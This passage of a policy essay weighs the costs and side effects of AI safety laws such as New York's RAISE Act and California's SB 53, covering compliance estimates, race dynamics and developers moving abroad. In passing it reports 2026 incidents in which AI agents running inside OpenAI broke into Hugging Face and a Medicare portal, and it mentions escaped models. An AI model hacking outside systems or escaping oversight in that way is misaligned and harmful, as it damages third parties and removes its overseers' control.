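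Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response* that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store shrank by more than 116,000 apps in a single day well before the law took effect. The total on Apple's store hardly changed in the months around the law's introduction.

Their objection is strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for those that never appeared. Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps fell by half on Apple's store, which a clean-up by Google cannot explain. However, the law covered so much of the world's app industry that they had no good comparison group of unaffected apps. New apps also became rarer before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was slowing down anyway.

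#### What frontier AI rules might cost

The published estimates for AI laws are much weaker evidence than this. Several come from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank whose analyst has criticised those laws. For AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used the same method on other rules and got much higher figures than the official ones. It calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable", which seems fair, but estimates from chatbots are not obviously more reliable.

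*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* gives a sense of scale, though it is an anonymous page that a user shared on Anthropic's Claude website, which labels it as unverified. It estimates that compliance would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 11% for one with $5 million. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the larger company could easily afford to comply.

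The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's, and that neither law is meant for small developers. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The experience of app developers under the GDPR is therefore a poor guide to these laws, though it would be a better guide to a rule covering every company that uses AI.

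AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* covers AB 1018, a proposal closer to that, which would regulate automated decisions. Estimates from four chatbots put the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. That is $200,000 to $600,000 a year, roughly the same range as in the frontier example. But the bill's definitions were so broad that California's State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. AEI's economy-wide total runs from billions of dollars to the low trillions, and AEI concedes that it includes more companies than the law would probably regulate.

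#### Whether the careful leave first

A badly designed rule can also drive out careful companies while careless ones survive. Suppose two small laboratories each have $7 million a year left after their other expenses. The careful one spends $4 million of this on precautions and keeps $3 million, while the careless one spends nothing on precautions. If a law requires $5 million of paperwork a year, the careful laboratory loses $2 million a year and closes, while the careless one still makes $2 million. If the law instead required the $4 million of precautions, both laboratories would be careful and could stay in business.

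The first law fails because it charges companies for something other than safety. But some useful measures, such as an outside audit, have a large fixed cost, and for these the uniform requirement itself is the problem. The usual solution is to exempt small companies or help them pay. This targets companies by size, so it has no bearing on whether a regulator should exempt large developers that seem careful.

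Losing a company may not make AI more dangerous, either. Armstrong and colleagues found that the winner of a race tends to be less safe when more teams compete, so a rule that reduced the number of frontier developers might relieve the pressure on those that remained. It would also reduce competition, and might drive out a laboratory that would have invented a better safeguard. As with apps, nobody can tell in advance which laboratory that would be.

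### When the minimum becomes the norm

A rule may also lead careful developers to do less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the maker cuts its own effort because the law makes another company responsible for the result. A rule could have a similar effect by changing what customers look for. Suppose a careful developer pays for thorough outside testing because hospitals prefer models tested that way. Once the law requires a basic test of everyone, hospitals may assume that any legal model is safe enough, and the developer would no longer gain anything by doing more.

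Courts could also weaken the incentive if they accepted compliance as proof that a company had taken reasonable care. The presumption in the early draft of California's SB 813 might have had this effect for certified models.

The retreat from safety pledges in 2026 is weak evidence that uniform rules make things worse. Several developers weakened their pledges after California had passed its law, but Anthropic tied its willingness to pause to its lead over competitors, which suggests that competition was a more important reason than any legal minimum.

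Where competition holds careful companies back, a legal minimum should lead them to do more on safety. In the earlier race example, a leader ahead by 0.2 could go no higher than a safety level of 0.2 and still win. If a law requires both companies to reach at least 0.3, the leader can go up to 0.5 and still win, because the rival can no longer go below 0.3. The leader's safety level more than doubles, to well above the legal minimum, and the chance of a disaster falls from 80% to 50%.

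A uniform minimum can reduce overall risk even if careful companies relax. In the earlier example, each careless company had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in a year and each careful one a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose a minimum halves the risk at the two careless companies but doubles it at the eight careful ones. The expected number of disasters a year falls from 0.0208 to 0.0116. The careful companies would have to become more than thirteen times as dangerous as before to cancel the improvement at the careless ones. But if the careless companies only filed the paperwork and their risk stayed the same, any relaxation by the careful ones would increase the total risk.

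This failure provides some of the best support for targeting of any considered here. If the law bound only developers with poor records, hospitals would not take legality as a sign of quality, and a careful developer would have a good record to protect. Targeting would still require a regulator that can recognise poor records. The argument also doesn't apply where otherwise careful companies cut corners only under competitive pressure, because they need the minimum to bind their rivals.

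### Prescribed measures that displace better ones

A law that prescribes a particular precaution can take staff and money away from a better one. AEI makes this complaint about the RAISE Act, which it thinks risks "prioritizing compliance over actual safety outcomes". A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a more balanced warning that precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI suddenly becomes more capable.

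The incidents of 2026 show how dictating developers' safety spending could go wrong. Suppose a legislature had decided in 2023 that the main danger was the release of an unsafe model, and had required every developer to spend most of its safety budget on testing finished models. Those tests might have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, because those agents were running inside OpenAI. If a developer with twenty safety engineers had to assign fifteen to release tests, it would have had five left to watch its internal agents.

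A rule that prescribes the wrong test fails in the same way at every company it binds, whether the rule is targeted or uniform. A uniform rule does more damage in one respect, because it also binds careful companies, which are the most likely to have found something better.

Uniform methods can also lead every developer to miss the same flaw. Suppose a new training technique that all ten developers use has a hidden flaw, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If they use ten unrelated tests, at least one developer will almost certainly find the flaw and can warn the others. If the law makes them all use the same test, there is a 10% chance that nobody finds it. This failure comes from requiring a uniform method, which a legislature can avoid while still binding every developer.

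Letting companies choose their methods makes compliance harder to check, and a careless developer will claim that its cheap method is an innovation. Regulators could require the standard test until an outside evaluator confirms that a company's alternative catches at least as many faults, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

### Moving out of reach

A developer can also avoid a rule by moving somewhere that does not have it, and the careless developers may be the ones who leave. Suppose a security law adds $1 million a year to each careful developer's costs and $5 million to each careless one's, and moving abroad costs the equivalent of $3 million a year. Only the careless developers leave. Their models are as dangerous as before, because a cyberattack or an escaped model can cross a border, but the regulator can no longer inspect them.

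Targeting would not help, since a law that bound only the two careless developers would give them the same reason to leave. The rules fail here because they cover only part of the world. Lighter rules for everyone would reduce the incentive to move but would also do less to make the careless developers safer.

Many governments worry more about falling behind foreign rivals than about losing a particular company. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight so that it can dominate AI. He argues that every major power can reason this way, so each removes its safeguards for fear of the others, and that the national security dangers of AI call for stronger regulation. This is a good reply to the claim that deregulation makes everyone safer, but it doesn't settle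 whether one country loses by regulating alone. That depends on how much the rule slows its developers.

How easily a company can escape a law depends on what brings the company under it. The GDPR applies based on whose data a firm uses, so a firm can't escape it just by moving its headquarters. New York's law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would still be covered if it kept operating its model in New York.

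Rules based on access to a market are harder to enforce against a laboratory that uses its models only for its own research, because it has no customers to lose. It could escape the law immediately by moving its staff and computers elsewhere. These rules are therefore weakest for the internal systems that regulators already know least about.

A company also gains less by moving if the rules are similar everywhere. CSIS finds that frontier AI bills in five American states share their core priorities with international approaches, although agreement is far from complete. A developer would avoid very few requirements by leaving California for New York, but could still avoid many by moving to a country with no such law.

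### Design features that limit the harm

Legislators can prevent the adapter problem by setting a minimum safety standard for model makers before or while regulating how models are used. The support for this comes from proofs and simulations by Laufer and colleagues, so it depends on their assumptions. Even if those assumptions are wrong and makers would not have cut their safety spending, the measure is fairly safe to adopt, because a standard set at their current level of care would cost them little.

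Size thresholds protect small companies from fixed costs, but they also discourage some growth, as shown by the French firms that stayed just under 50 employees. Thresholds based on cost or compute also need clear standards for what a company has to count, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out. Legislators could instead delay an expensive duty until AI tools can do most of the compliance work, which would help small companies without exempting them permanently. It would be hard to decide when the tools are good enough, particularly if the companies that want the delay also make the tools.

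The law can keep a minimum standard from becoming the norm by holding companies liable for harm even when they comply. In Shavell's model, this gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard, though it works poorly for disasters that cost more than the company owns. Publishing each developer's audit results, rather than only whether it passed, would let customers keep rewarding developers that do more than the minimum, if customers read the results.

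The audit reform in Gujarat is experimental evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can reduce compliance that exists only on paper. Plants polluted less after the reform, although the legal limits had not changed. The reform did more good than exempting the cleaner plants could have, because nobody could have confidently identified them.

Review dates let a legislature correct a rule that is too weak or prescribes the wrong thing, but only if it acts on them. Passing a weak law first may make a stronger one more likely by getting people used to regulation, or less likely if legislators decide that they have dealt with the problem. Michael Dickens, who favours an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, considers both possibilities in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026) and finds the evidence unclear. He points out that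 supporting laws such as SB 53 need not crowd out a stronger bill when none is on offer. A legislature that has to choose between a weak bill and a stronger one has more reason to hold out for the stronger one, especially if the weak bill covers only the companies that adapt models.
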